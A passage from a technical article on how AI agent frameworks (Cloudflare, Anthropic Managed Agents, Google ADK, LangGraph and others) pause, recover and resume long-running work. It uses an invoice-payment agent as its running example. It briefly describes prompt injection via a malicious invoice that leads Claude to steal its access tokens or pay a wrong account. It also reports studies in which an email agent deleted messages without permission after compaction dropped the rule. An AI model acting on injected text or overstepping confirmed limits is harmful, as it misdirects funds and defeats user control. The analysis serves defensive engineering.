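Temporal uses replay to work out where the program was, but with fibers the developer has to write that part, and it is easy to get wrong. The default recovery function logs a warning and deletes the entry, so a developer who doesn't replace it loses the interrupted task. If the recovery function fails with an error, the SDK tries again at later checks, but for an ordinary fiber it gives up after 24 hours by default and discards the entry.

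The example in *Long-running agents* has two small mistakes in how it recovers. Its fiber gathers resources for a task, stashes them, and then hands the task to a sub-agent. The recovery function reads the phase from the snapshot without checking that a snapshot exists. If the agent were evicted while gathering resources, there would be no snapshot to read, and recovery would fail at each attempt until the SDK dropped the task. If the agent is evicted after the first stash, the example restarts the whole task and gathers the resources again, although they are in the snapshot.

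In return, the control code doesn't have to be deterministic, and a deployment can change the order of steps without breaking sleeping agents. An agent that wakes after a deployment normally runs the new code, so it would apply the two-approval rule that a pinned Temporal run would miss. As with Continue-As-New, the new code must be able to read the state the old code saved.

How an agent recovers from an interrupted model call depends on the provider. With OpenAI's Responses API, the agent can save the response's ID and later fetch the finished reply without using extra tokens. Models on Cloudflare's own service can continue from the partial text. For Anthropic's models, Cloudflare suggests saving the partial reply and adding a message asking the model to continue. This costs more, and the continuation may differ from what the first call would have produced. The SDK also records when the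 interrupted turn began, so a developer can choose not to resume a reply that is hours old.

Cloudflare recommends a different product, Workflows, for processes with many steps. Workflows retries each step separately and has a built-in wait for human approval. A developer who keeps the approval inside the agent has to build that wait from saved state and a handler.

### An approval delivered twice

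Webhooks usually have at-least-once delivery, so an agent may receive the same one twice. If the company's approval system reports the manager's decision but the agent's confirmation gets lost, the system sends the same webhook again a minute later.

The SDK's startFiber function is meant for this case. The developer passes an idempotency key, such as the webhook's ID, and the SDK stores a record under that key before the work begins. It can then confirm the webhook at once and do the work in the background. When the second delivery arrives with the same key, the SDK finds the record and returns the existing job's status instead of starting a new job. The record stays after the job ends, so the SDK can also recognize a repeat that arrives the next day.

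The key determines which messages the agent treats as repeats. If the manager presses "approve" twice, the approval system may send two webhooks with different IDs. A key based on the webhook's ID would let both through, while one based on the invoice and the approval request would catch the second. The agent also has to keep each record for as long as repeats might arrive. Cloudflare's example deletes finished records after a week, so it would treat a webhook repeated after that as new.

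Cloudflare recommends startFiber for jobs "that must be accepted exactly once", but a job accepted once may still be carried out more than once. If the object goes down halfway through the payment, the SDK marks the job as interrupted and calls the recovery function, which may contact the bank again. The agent therefore needs one key for the incoming approval and another for the outgoing payment.

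The record can also differ from what the code is doing. When someone cancels a job, the SDK marks it as aborted and sends the running function a signal. A function that doesn't check for the signal keeps running, so it could pay an invoice after the job is marked as aborted.

### A second message during a model call

An object runs one piece of JavaScript at a time, so if a handler reads the invoice's status and changes it without waiting in between, no other handler can interfere. But much of an agent's work is waiting, and Lumenize explains that the object lets other messages in whenever its code waits for input or output.

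Suppose the manager's approval arrives at 10:00:00. The handler reads the status, finds nothing that blocks payment, and calls the model to prepare it, which takes 20 seconds. At 10:00:05 the manager notices the supplier is wrong and withdraws the approval. A second handler starts, saves the status "withdrawn" and confirms this to the manager. At 10:00:20 the model's reply arrives, and the first handler pays the invoice because it still uses the status it read 20 seconds earlier. This happens even though no two lines of code ran at the same moment and the handlers started in the order the messages arrived.

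In Lumenize's test, each transaction took about 16 milliseconds inside the object. An object that finished one transaction before starting the next would handle about 62 per second, but with this interleaving the measured peak was 410 per second.

Waiting for the object's own storage is a partial exception. Cloudflare's *Durable Objects*, a blog post about an earlier version of the platform, describes a counter meant to give every caller a different number. Two requests could read the same value before either had saved the next one, even though the object was single-threaded. Cloudflare changed the platform so that such code behaves as expected. The object can still process other messages while it waits for an outside model or bank to respond.

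The first handler should therefore read the status again after the model replies and stop if it has changed. Lumenize similarly uses version tags. Each request includes the version of the data it is based on, and the object rejects the request if that version is out of date. Rereading the status shortens the period in which a withdrawal can be missed, but one can still arrive after the payment request has left for the bank.

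Finishing each message before starting the next would also prevent the mix-up, and the SDK's class for chat agents has queued turns this way since March 2026. This makes the order predictable, but the withdrawal has to wait until the turn that pays the invoice ends, so a message meant to stop an agent should be able to bypass the queue.

### What sleeping saves, and how long waking takes

Cloudflare claims that a hibernated agent uses no compute. For 10,000 agents that are each active 1 per cent of the time, it says ordinary servers would need 10,000 instances running around the clock, while Durable Objects would have about 100 active at any moment.

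The figure of 100 is correct as an average. If the agents wake independently, the number running at once has a standard deviation of √(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 10, so it would rarely exceed 130. Agents with a common schedule don't wake independently. If all 10,000 start at 9 a.m. and work for 14.4 minutes, which is 1% of a day, they all run at once and then sleep until the next day. The average is still 100, and the peak is 100 times as high.

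This could easily happen, because the sample agent on the same page schedules a daily deadline check for 9 a.m. in its start-up code, which every agent of that type would run. Even if the platform can handle 10,000 objects starting together, the model provider and the mail server get all their requests at once. If each agent makes one model call within the first minute, that is about 167 calls per second, compared with fewer than three per second if the calls are spread over an hour. A developer could spread them by deriving each agent's start time from its name.

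The 1 per cent also depends on how quickly an agent leaves memory. The sample agent wakes every 30 minutes to synchronise its progress. If that takes two seconds and the agent hibernates ten seconds later, it is in memory for 0.7 per cent of the day. If a leftover timer prevents hibernation, the agent stays in memory for 70 to 140 seconds after synchronising instead of ten, which raises the share to between 4 and 8 per cent. For 10,000 agents, this raises the average number in memory from 67 to between 400 and 790.

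The comparison with 10,000 servers also overstates the product's advantage. Few companies would give every sleeping agent its own server, and an idle run in Temporal doesn't have to stay in a worker's memory either.

There is little independent evidence on how long an agent takes to wake. In *New Kids*, Schirmer, Wiegand and colleagues (2026) ran more than 38 million function calls on seven platforms between November 2025 and January 2026 and found almost no delay from cold starts on Cloudflare. But they tested Workers, which keep no state and can start in whichever data centre receives the request. In *Cloudflare DO Facets in practice*, Larry Maccherone, the founder of Lumenize, gives the closest measurement for Durable Objects, about 1.5 seconds for a cold wake. One developer reported this figure for one application, so it may not be typical of the platform. A delay of that length wouldn't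 matter for an invoice agent that has waited three days, but a caller on the telephone would notice it.

### How a parent holds its sub-agents' alarms

A company might have one agent for its accounts department and a sub-agent for each invoice. In the Agents SDK, each sub-agent runs on the same machine as its parent but has its own SQLite database.

A Durable Object can have only one alarm set, so an agent with several schedules keeps them in a table and sets the alarm for the next one due. A sub-agent has no alarm. Cloudflare's *Sub-agents* explains that the top-level parent holds the only one, and the SDK records which sub-agent each scheduled task belongs to. If the sub-agent for invoice 2041 schedules a reminder for the next day, both it and the parent can go to sleep. When the reminder is due, the platform wakes the parent, and the SDK passes the task to the sub-agent, which runs it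 with its own data. Interrupted fibers are recovered by the same route. This came with Cloudflare's *agents@0.12.0* in spring 2026. Since June, a parent can also start a sub-agent in the background and end its own turn. Cloudflare's *Agents SDK adds background sub-agents and a unified turn entry point* (2026) says that such a run survives evictions.

This arrangement makes the parent a single point of failure for timers. If a faulty deployment keeps the accounts agent from starting, the reminders for all its invoices might not go out, even though the sub-agents' data is intact. Destroying the parent deletes its alarm, so nothing can wake its sub-agents on schedule.

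A parent can also forcibly stop a single sub-agent, which stops that agent's own sub-agents too. Their storage remains, and the stopped agent starts again the next time the parent calls it. To keep invoice 2041 from being paid, an operator would therefore also have to cancel its schedules or save a status that its handlers check before they pay.

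## How Anthropic's Managed Agents keep the record outside the program

A Cloudflare agent's code and database belong to one object. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, at first coupled the parts of its hosted agents even more closely, then separated them. Its April 2026 engineering post, *Scaling Managed Agents*, describes the change.

Managed Agents is a beta service in which Anthropic runs the harness for its customers. In the first version, a single container held the harness, the sandbox where Claude ran code and edited files, and the session (Anthropic's name for a run's event log). The harness could edit files directly, and the engineers didn't have to design interfaces between services. But when a container failed, the session was lost too. An invoice agent whose container failed on the second day would have had no record of asking the manager.

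When a container stopped responding, the engineers could see only a stream of events, in which a bug in the harness, a lost network packet and a dead container all looked the same. Opening a shell inside the container would have shown more, but it often held customers' data, so in practice they could hardly debug it. The design also assumed that everything Claude worked on was in the container. Customers who wanted Claude to work inside a private network had to connect that network to Anthropic's or run the harness themselves.

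### What happens when one part fails

Anthropic moved the harness out of the container and the session out of both. The parts now work together through a few calls:

| Call | What it does |
|---|---|
| emitEvent(id, event) | Adds an event to the session's log |
| wake(sessionId) | Starts a new harness for a session |
| getSession(id) | Fetches the session's log |
| getEvents() | Reads a chosen stretch of the log |
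| execute(name, input) → string | Runs a tool, in the sandbox or elsewhere, and returns text |
| provision({resources}) | Sets up a new sandbox from a standard recipe |

Suppose the company requires a person's confirmation before the invoice agent can use its payment tool. With the event names from Anthropic's *Session event stream*, the main entries in the log would be:

| Event | Contents |
|---|---|
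| user.message | The invoice |
| agent.mcp_tool_use | Pay $500 to the supplier |
| session.status_idle | Waiting for confirmation of that call |
| user.tool_confirmation | "Allow", three days later |
| agent.mcp_tool_result | The bank's reference number |

Anthropic requires the confirmation to include the ID of the tool call it answers, so the manager's "allow" applies only to one recorded call for one amount. A later call for $600 would need its own confirmation. As on Cloudflare, the company's own code has to check who sent the confirmation.

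The harness can crash safely while the agent waits, because it stores nothing that has to survive a crash. When the answer comes, `wake` starts a new harness, which fetches the log with `getSession` and continues from the last event. The new harness only has to build the next model call from the recorded events, unlike a Temporal worker, which reruns old control code against the log. Anthropic can therefore change the harness while sessions sleep.

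If the sandbox fails, the harness keeps running. Its `execute` call returns an error, which it passes to Claude like any other tool error. If Claude decides to retry, the harness can use `provision` to set up a new container from the recipe. This recreates the starting environment, but files the agent made later survive only if the service has a checkpoint of them.

A sandbox failure, unlike a clean harness recovery, appears in Claude's conversation as an error, and Claude chooses what to do next. Leaving the choice to Claude is useful when a test script is interrupted, but riskier when a command has changed something outside the sandbox, because the error doesn't show how much of the command ran before the container failed.

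Anthropic leaves a similar gap for harness crashes. If the harness crashes after sending the payment request but before recording the result, the log contains an agent.mcp_tool_use event with no matching result. Anthropic's post doesn't specify whether the new harness then repeats the call, reports an error to Claude or waits for a person, and "resume from the last event" is consistent with all three. The post also doesn't specify whether the harness always records a call before making it, or how the service stops a harness wrongly presumed to have crashed from working alongside its replacement.

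The public statuses don't settle this either. Anthropic's *Session operations* defines "rescheduling" as the service retrying after a temporary error, but doesn't specify which step it repeats. A session is "idle" both when it has finished its work and when it is waiting for a manager, so an operator looking for forgotten invoices has to check why each session stopped.

### Faster starts

Separating the parts also shortened the time to first token, which is how long a session takes to start replying after it accepts work. Anthropic reports that the median fell by roughly 60 per cent and the 95th percentile by over 90 per cent. Previously, every session had to wait for a container, clone its code repository, start a process and fetch pending events, even if Claude only needed to answer a question. Now the first model call can start as soon as the service reads the pending events from the log.

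The larger drop at the 95th percentile fits this explanation, since container setup probably caused many of the slowest starts. If the median fell by 60 per cent and the 95th percentile by more than 90 per cent, the ratio between them shrank by more than a factor of four. These are Anthropic's own measurements, and it gives no times in seconds, so a 60 per cent reduction could mean a drop from ten seconds to four or from one second to 0.4.

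The timing of container setup has also changed since April. The original post says the service creates a container only when Claude calls for one. Anthropic's *Start a session* says the sandbox starts setting up as soon as the session exists, so that the first tool call doesn't wait for it. In both versions, the first model call doesn't wait for the container.

### Credentials the sandbox can't reach

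In the single-container design, code that Claude wrote ran in the same container as the agent's credentials. An attacker could hide an instruction in an invoice, a technique called prompt injection, and get Claude to read the access tokens from its own environment. With those tokens, the attacker could start new sessions without any of the original restrictions. Anthropic considered giving the tokens narrower permissions, but that would have relied on guessing what Claude couldn't do with a limited token, and such guesses become less reliable as models improve.

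The service keeps access tokens out of the sandbox's reach by storing them in a vault, which is separate encrypted storage. When Claude calls an external tool over MCP, the call goes through a proxy that looks up the credentials for that session and adds them to the request. The harness never handles them either. For code repositories, the April post describes a different method. The service uses the repository's access token to connect the sandbox to git during setup, so Claude can push and pull without handling the token. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (June 2026) says the vault also holds the tokens for GitHub repositories.

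The vault is convenient for an agent that sleeps because Anthropic renews the tokens in it. A token that the agent held in memory on Monday might have expired by Thursday, but with the vault, the agent keeps its access to the bank until someone revokes it.

Isolation prevents theft of the credential but not misuse of the tool. If a malicious invoice leads Claude to call the payment tool with the wrong account number, the proxy will still add a valid credential to the request. The confirmation step protects against this if the manager checks the account number.

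### How a woken model learns where it was

A new harness can continue once it has the full log, but the model receives only what the harness puts in its next call. The harness can build that call in several ways.

The harness can send the whole conversation again, which loses nothing as long as the text fits in the context window. It can send a summary that the model wrote earlier (compaction). It can also start from a summary and let the model or the harness read parts of the log when they need detail. Anthropic designed `getEvents` for this, for example to reread the events that led up to a particular action. Or the developer can define the agent's position in the task as a named value, which the harness includes in every call.

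Google uses named values in a tutorial for its Agent Development Kit (ADK), a library for building agents. In the tutorial, *Build Long-running AI agents that pause, resume, and never lose context*, Saboo and Dong (2026) build an agent that guides a new employee through two weeks of onboarding. The agent sends a welcome packet, waits for signed documents, has another agent create the accounts, waits for a laptop to arrive and sends a schedule for the first day.

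The agent's database has a field called current_step, with six possible values from START to COMPLETED. Whenever the agent runs, ADK inserts that value into the model's instructions, along with the employee's details and a list of what the agent is waiting for. The instructions include a rule for each step. At WELCOME_SENT, for instance, the model should explain that it is waiting for signatures and call no tools. When the employee signs, a webhook calls a handler that changes the step to DOCUMENTS_SIGNED and then runs the model with the updated instructions.

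Saboo and Dong give three reasons for not relying on the full conversation. Old messages lead the model to mistake its current step, resending them is expensive, and after a pause of several days the model often invents past approvals. They provide no measurements. The third reason needs some interpretation, because a pause can't affect a model that receives the same text after three days as after three seconds. If errors do follow long pauses, the likely causes are the length of the conversation and the lack of any message about what happened in the meantime, and a named step helps with both.

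In Saboo and Dong's code, the sequence of named steps is mostly text in the instructions, and neither the welcome-packet tool nor the webhook handler checks the current step before changing it. The state machine therefore enforces the sequence less strictly than their tutorial suggests when it says the agent can't skip a step. If the signature service sent its webhook again after the laptop had arrived, the handler would move the agent back to DOCUMENTS_SIGNED, and the model would have the accounts created a second time. For the invoice agent, the payment function should run only if its own code confirms that the step is APPROVED.

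The tutorial's tests also don't cover the problem that motivated the design. One test simulates a 48-hour wait by setting current_step to IT_PROVISIONED, then checks that the agent continues correctly. This shows that the model can follow a named step, but not that it can still do so with two weeks of conversation in its context. The tutorial's code doesn't remove that conversation.

A named state also holds only what the developer planned for. An invoice agent might have fields for the amount, supplier and approval. If the manager adds "but wait until Friday", that condition needs its own field or some other way to reach the model.

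### What each method costs

Providers charge by the token, a word fragment, and they charge much less for text they have recently processed. With prompt caching, a provider stores its processed form of the beginning of a call and reuses it when the next call begins with exactly the same text. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, the stored form lasts five minutes by default, or an hour for a higher price, and each use restarts that period, so it will have expired after three days without a call.

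For Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic's *Pricing* gives $4 per million tokens of ordinary input, $5 for writing text to the five-minute cache, $0.20 for reading from it and $20 for output. Suppose that the invoice agent has exchanged many documents with the supplier:

- The conversation is 100,000 tokens long when the agent goes to sleep, including 5,000 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions.
- After waking, the agent makes five model calls in quick succession.
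- A summary is 3,000 tokens long, and the model writes it before the sleep, while the conversation is still cached.
- Reading the log takes one extra call and adds 10,000 tokens.
- A named task state takes up 500 tokens.

The new messages and replies after waking cost about the same with every method, so the table leaves them out.

| What the model receives | Before the sleep | First call after waking | Later calls | Total |
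|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full conversation | $0 | $0.50 | $0.08 | $0.58 |
| Summary | $0.08 | $0.04 | $0.01 | $0.13 |
| Summary and part of the log | $0.08 | $0.04 | $0.07 | $0.19 |
| Named task state | $0 | $0.03 | less than $0.01 | $0.03 |

If the manager had answered within five minutes, the first call with the full conversation would have cost $0.02 instead of $0.50. Keeping the cache alive for three days isn't worthwhile, because it would take at least 864 extra calls, one every five minutes, and reading the conversation each time would cost $17.28 in total. If the harness requests the summary only after the wait, the summary costs $0.46 instead of $0.08, because the model has to process the whole conversation at the full price.

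Saving 55 cents on processing a $500 invoice isn't worth the risk of losing an instruction, so the company might as well send the full conversation. The cost matters more for an agent that wakes more often. If an agent wakes every 30 minutes for a month and makes one call each time, resending the same 100,000 tokens would cost $576 without caching and about $30 with the one-hour cache, which never expires on this schedule.

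Google puts the current step in the instructions, which would undo much of that saving on Anthropic's API. A cached beginning can be reused only if it matches exactly, and the instructions come before the conversation. So when current_step changes, the provider has to process the instructions and everything after them again. Putting the step in the newest message avoids this.

Anthropic charges $0.08 per hour while a session is running and nothing for running time while it waits. The invoice agent's two minutes of work therefore cost less than a third of a cent in running time.

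### What compaction loses, and who can find it

Summaries tend to preserve the goal of a task better than the rules for carrying it out. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, tested several frontier models on tasks long enough to need compaction. In one benchmark, agents had to rebuild a program from scratch under three rules: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. On average, about one of the three rules was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth.

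This loss hardly showed in the scores. For the two models with the largest context windows that compacted often enough to test, results barely changed when compaction happened earlier and more often. Salle and colleagues attribute this to the agents' progress being in files they could reread, whereas the rules were only in the first message. A company that judges its invoice agent by how many invoices it pays could miss the same kind of loss. In real coding sessions, compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone about six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

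In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that the summarizers they tested kept on average only 17 per cent of constraints such as "do not delete any emails until I confirm". In one experiment, an email agent deleted messages without permission in 30 of 100 sessions after compaction and in none before it. In 28 of those 30, the summary had dropped the constraint. Most of the models tested were small or openly available, and a small OpenAI model kept between 6.7 and 98 per cent of constraints depending on the setting, so the average is weak evidence about any particular product.

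Choosing a better moment for compaction probably won't solve this. Wang and colleagues found that summaries of shorter conversations kept more constraints, which favours compacting early. But compacting early means compacting more often, and Salle and colleagues found that rules disappeared as compactions accumulated. In their tests, Wang and colleagues kept more than 90 per cent of the constraints by taking them out of the conversation, storing them separately and adding them back after each summary.

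With Managed Agents, a developer can get part of this protection by putting fixed rules in the system prompt, the standing instructions a harness normally sends with every call. Those rules don't depend on the summary. But the system prompt can't change during a session, so a sleeping agent would miss a new two-approval rule, as a pinned Temporal run would. On some models, the company can add the new rule as a system message, which becomes another event in the conversation.

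When compaction summarizes the context window, any rules and facts it drops are still in the session log. Anthropic gives this as a reason for storing the session separately from the context window, since removed messages "are recoverable only if they are stored". If the summary omits "wait until Friday", `getEvents` can still fetch the original sentence from the session.

But the model needs a reason to look at the record. *Beyond Compaction* (2026), a paper that proposes an alternative to summaries, points out that the compacted text alone doesn't reveal its errors. A summary that reads "the manager approved the $500 payment" seems complete, so a model that receives it has no reason to check whether the approval had a condition.

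Salle and colleagues tested something close to this. In one version of their setup, the harness saved the full conversation to a file before each compaction, and the summary included the file's location. This didn't clearly beat an ordinary summary on any of the three benchmarks, and one model's average score for reproducing research papers fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. These results suggest that access to the old text isn't enough to make an agent use it well, though the scores measure success at the task and don't show how often agents recovered a lost rule.

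Instead, the harness could fetch the manager's confirmation and the surrounding messages before every payment and add them to the model's context. This would cost a few cents and wouldn't depend on the model suspecting a mistake. But the developer would have to know in advance which actions need the check, which is easier for payments than for open-ended work.

People can also read the log. Managed Agents records when a compaction happened, so an investigator knows where to start. According to Anthropic's *Inspect sessions and track usage*, the session viewer shows every tool call with its input and result, but only Developers and Admins can open it. The manager who wrote "wait until Friday" would probably have to ask one of them. Checking the summary is harder on some platforms. OpenAI returns its compacted context in an encrypted form not meant for people to read, so a customer would have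 to compare the agent's later behaviour with a stored copy of the original conversation.

Finding the sentence on Monday doesn't reverse a payment sent on Thursday. Deleting the session to tidy up finished work also deletes its events, including the last copy of the condition on Anthropic's side.

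## What five agent frameworks did when a paused run was resumed

Temporal and Anthropic's Managed Agents both recover a run from a log of events. LangGraph, the framework used by the 433 systems that Mastouri and colleagues examined, resumes from saved checkpoints instead.

A developer builds a LangGraph agent as a graph. Each node is a function that reads the shared state and returns changes to it, and the connections between nodes determine what runs next. The invoice agent could have one node each for reading the invoice, getting approval, paying and filing the receipt. According to LangChain, which develops LangGraph, the framework saves a checkpoint after each step, and a step runs one node or several in parallel. Checkpoints belong to a thread, and the caller chooses the thread's ID. If the caller uses "invoice-2041", any process that can reach the database can load that invoice's latest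 checkpoint.

The developer also chooses when LangGraph writes to storage:

| Mode | When LangGraph saves | What a crash can cost the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| exit | When the run finishes, fails or pauses for an answer | Its record of every step since the last pause, including a payment |
| async | While the next step runs | Its record of the latest step |
| sync | Before the next step starts | Its record of the step in progress |

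Even exit mode saves the state when the agent pauses for the manager, so the modes differ mainly in what is lost if the process crashes while the agent is working. In exit and async modes, the first node can start before any checkpoint is in storage. If the process crashes then, the thread looks like one that was never started, and the invoice is lost without an error. LangChain suggests that companies record each accepted job in separate storage before starting the run.

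### The code that runs again after an approval

A node pauses by calling `interrupt` with a question such as "Pay $500?". The function ends the node early by raising an exception, the signal programs normally use to report errors. LangGraph saves the state and passes the question to the caller. When the manager answers, the caller invokes the graph again with the same thread ID and a resume command containing the answer.

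LangChain warns that the node then restarts from its first line. Suppose one node emails the manager, asks for approval and pays:

| Code in the node | First pass | After the approval |
|---|---|---|
| Email the manager | Sends an email | Sends a second email |
| `interrupt("Pay $500?")` | Ends the node | Returns "approved" |
| Pay the invoice | Not reached | Pays $500 |

The second email goes out even though nothing has failed. The developer can prevent this by putting the email in its own node before the one that pauses, because LangGraph doesn't rerun earlier nodes when it resumes. LangChain also advises developers to have the agent reread prices and policies after a long pause, before acting on them. An invoice agent would then notice if the company had introduced a rule requiring two approvals during the three-day pause.

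The restart causes problems for some developers. In *Pre-interrupt() code re-runs on resume*, a thread on LangChain's forum, Anthony reported duplicate log lines after every resume and asked for a supported way to detect that a node was resuming. Another participant answered that there was none, and that running the code again was "the contract". The participant suggested splitting the node or writing a marker to the graph's state so that the second pass could skip the work. But the marker would have to be saved before the interrupt, and LangGraph normally saves a node's output only when the node finishes. Anthony's team decided to split the node.

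Two other details can make an interrupt fail as a safety check. When a node calls `interrupt` several times, LangGraph matches the answers to the calls by position. Suppose a manager must approve a $500 payment and then the supplier's new bank account. If the code skips the first call when the node runs again, the manager's "yes" to the payment becomes the answer about the account. `interrupt` also pauses the run by raising an exception, which a general error handler around the call can catch. The node then carries on without pausing and, depending on the code that follows, could pay without approval.

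### Six properties of a correct resume

Other frameworks have different rules from LangGraph's about what may run again. In *Resume Means Resume*, a preprint from August 2026, independent researcher Sajjad Khan proposed six properties that any framework should have when it resumes a run, then tested five frameworks against them.

| Property | Meaning | For the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix continuation | The run continues from its last recorded state, or from an identical state that the system rebuilds from its records | It resumes with "approved, $500", not with an unread invoice |
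| Effect exactly-once | Each external effect happens at most once, however often the run stops and resumes | The supplier gets one payment |
| Fork determinism | If someone deliberately reruns a pause with a new answer, the new branch follows the new answer | A tester goes back to the approval and enters "rejected", and this branch doesn't pay |
| Checkpoint validity | The system refuses to save state that doesn't fit the declared format | A missing amount causes an error immediately, not three days later |
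| Consume-once | Only one resume can use up a pause, and a repeated delivery has no effect | The approval arrives twice, and the agent acts on it once |
| Recovery determinism | Two recoveries from the same records skip and repeat the same steps | The agent makes the same choice about resending the email, whichever server restarts it |

A framework that refused every resume would have all six properties, so Khan also requires that runs can eventually finish.

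Fork determinism and consume-once can conflict when a second "approved" arrives for a pause that the agent has already left. If the network delivered the manager's answer twice, the agent should ignore the second copy. If a tester deliberately went back to rerun the agent with the same answer, the agent should start a new branch and carry out the action there. If the message is identical in both cases, a program that always responds the same way gets one of them wrong. A program that chooses at random still gets at least one case wrong at least half the time, because the probabilities of the two correct responses add up to at most one. The message therefore needs a field that distinguishes a retry from a fork, and LangGraph's resume command has none.

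Khan also built a formal model of a system with all six properties and had software check every state the model could reach, 7.4 million in the largest run. This shows that the properties are compatible, but it isn't evidence about any framework.

### What the tests found

Khan tested a fixed release of each framework and replaced the model with ordinary Python functions, so a repeated action couldn't come from a model choosing differently the second time. Each function with a side effect increased a counter when it ran. In the tests with a database, it also added a row to a separate ledger that the framework couldn't change. The main tests simulated crashes with exceptions. Khan repeated the important tests by killing the process after it had saved its work, then resuming the run in a new process.

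| Framework | Documented behaviour | Measured behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph 1.2.9 | Completed work doesn't run again | Correct after an interrupt, but after a crash a completed task ran again |
| CrewAI 1.15.2, restoring a checkpoint | The run resumes "without re-running completed work" | A completed method ran again |
| LlamaIndex Workflows 2.22.2 | Code before a wait may run again, so developers must make it safe to repeat | It ran again; a different pattern, with the wait between two steps, repeated nothing |
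| pydantic-graph 1.107.1 | An interrupted run can resume from a saved file | After a crash inside a node, the framework couldn't restore its own file |
| AutoGen AgentChat 0.7.5 | The caller stores the agent's state and loads it again | Loading it twice repeated no effects, and altered state caused an error |

The five frameworks behave differently even where none of them violates its guarantees. If a developer moved the invoice agent from LangGraph to LlamaIndex Workflows and kept the same sequence of steps, the agent could send a different number of emails.

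CrewAI's result was the hardest to notice. The test program had two methods. The first added 1 to a number in the agent's state and the second added 10, so a correct run ended at 11. Khan made the second method crash and then restored the run. With CrewAI's older persistence feature, for which Khan found no documented promise, the number ended at 12 because the first method had run twice. The newer checkpoint feature also ran the first method twice, but the number ended at 11 because CrewAI had rebuilt the state from its starting values. The repeat was detectable only from the separate count of effects. If the first method had paid an invoice, the agent's state would have looked correct even though the invoice had been paid twice.

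A two-task LangGraph run wrote to storage five times, and after a kill at any of the first four points, LangGraph repeated work it had already completed. Whether this breaks a promise depends partly on how one reads the documentation. LangChain promises that "you don't re-run the successful nodes", but the passage describes one node failing while others in the same step succeed, and may not cover the death of the whole process. Khan accepts that a clarification from the maintainers could change the verdict from a broken promise to a documented limit, though the measurement would stay the same.

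LangGraph also failed the test of fork determinism. Khan resumed the same checkpoint twice, first with True and then with False, and the run followed True both times. LangGraph had stored the second answer but didn't use it. In a version of the test with two Claude models, the second resume supplied a different decision, but the agent called its tool again with the old value in all 80 runs. An operator who returned to the invoice agent's approval and entered "rejected" could therefore cause a second payment. LangChain's documentation doesn't mention this and states that a run from an earlier checkpoint always triggers its interrupts again.

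In the test of checkpoint validity, LangGraph saved a list containing an item of the wrong type without raising an error. If the last step of a run saved the list, the problem went unnoticed until other code checked the data. If an earlier step saved it, the next step failed, and so did later attempts to read the thread.

pydantic-graph avoided duplicate effects after a mid-node crash only because it didn't resume at all. When Khan killed its process between nodes, it restored the run and completed it correctly. Version 2 of the library no longer includes the feature.

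The three-day wait was safe. On all three frameworks that can hold a run at a pause, Khan killed the process while it was waiting for an answer. The pause survived, earlier effects did not repeat, and the gated action ran once when the answer came. The failures happened while agents were working or when an answer arrived in an unusual way.

### One approval that reaches several processes

The most serious failure occurred when two processes delivered the same approval to LangGraph at nearly the same time. The approved action ran twice in all ten of Khan's attempts. When Khan delivered the approval twice in sequence, LangGraph ignored the second delivery. A company with several servers could encounter this failure if two different processes handle a double click or a repeated webhook.

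For the invoice agent, the race would go as follows:

1. Process A loads the checkpoint and finds a pause that is waiting for an answer.
2. Process B loads the same checkpoint and finds the same pause.
3. A runs the payment node with its approval and pays $500.
4. B runs the payment node with its approval and pays $500.
5. The database ends up with a record of one branch, and neither process reports an error.

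If the two processes carry different answers, each acts on its own. An approval and a rejection that arrive together could both take effect.

Khan then varied the number of processes, *k*, between 2 and 16 and spread their arrivals over up to 25 milliseconds. Across two databases, SQLite and PostgreSQL, this gave 40 combinations, each run ten times. Each of the 400 runs should have produced one effect, but together they produced 2,628, compared with 2,640 if every process had produced an effect. Saturation, which Khan defines as the average number of effects divided by *k*, was 1.0 in 36 of the 40 combinations and never below 0.933. When 16 processes arrived together, one approval led to 16 effects in every run on both databases.

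A computer with a single processor core gave similar results, so the processes don't have to run at literally the same moment. What matters is how long the node takes. Khan added a delay to the node and let four processes deliver one approval. On SQLite, the average number of effects was:

| Delay in the node | Arrivals together | Spread over 0.5 s | Spread over 1 s | Spread over 3 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
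| None | 4 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 s | 4 | 4 | 3.1 | 1.5 |
| 2 s | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3.6 |

A node that waits for a model or a bank can take much longer than two seconds. If the payment node first spends 20 seconds on a model call, a webhook resent after ten seconds would probably cause a second payment.

The cause is a gap between when a process reads the pause and when it claims it. LangGraph records the answer in the background while the node runs, and other processes can still find the pause open until the step ends. PostgreSQL's row locks don't prevent this, because no single database operation both checks that the pause is open and closes it. On Cloudflare, both approvals would reach the same instance, which could compare them, but its handlers can also interleave.

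Khan first tried to fix the problem by making the database reject a second attempt to record an answer. The rejection worked, but it came too late, because the process that made the second attempt had already carried out the action. The commit rule in Durable Functions has the same limit.

The second repair moves the claim to when a process loads the checkpoint. The process first inserts a row into the shared database, with the thread and checkpoint as a unique key. If two processes try this at once, the database accepts one row and rejects the other, and the process whose row was rejected gets an error before its node starts. Checking and claiming the pause are therefore a single atomic operation. With this repair, the action happened once in each of ten runs on each database, and once in each of ten more runs with the two processes on separate machines.

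LangGraph uses the same call to load a checkpoint for execution and to display it, so with the repair on, a dashboard that looked up the waiting invoice could claim the pause and block the real approval, as happened in Khan's tests. Khan therefore leaves the repair off by default, and code that only inspects a run must declare that it is doing so. Any such claim also needs a rule for what happens if the winning process crashes before it finishes. Releasing the claim would let another process pay without knowing whether the first one already had.

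All these results come from one author, Khan, who also distributes the repair. The test code was still private when the preprint appeared, so other researchers couldn't easily rerun it, and Khan ran the checks on additional machines himself. The evidence is firmer for the ignored second answer, the invalid saved state and CrewAI's repeated method, because users had already reported those problems. Khan cites no such report for the concurrent approvals. The tests show that the failures can happen, but not how often they happen in real companies. A company that already queues messages before they reach LangGraph and handles one per thread at a time would avoid the race between concurrent approvals.

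Results can also change with the software version. Khan withdrew an early finding about CrewAI when it didn't recur with pinned versions. Two faults that users had reported in LangGraph's 1.1 releases were absent from 1.2.9, but the ignored second answer and the invalid saved state occurred in all five releases tested, from 1.0.5 on. LangChain says that since version 1.2.12, developers can require an answer to match a declared format. This would catch a malformed approval, but it doesn't limit how many processes can use a valid one.

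### Do checkpoints count as durable execution?

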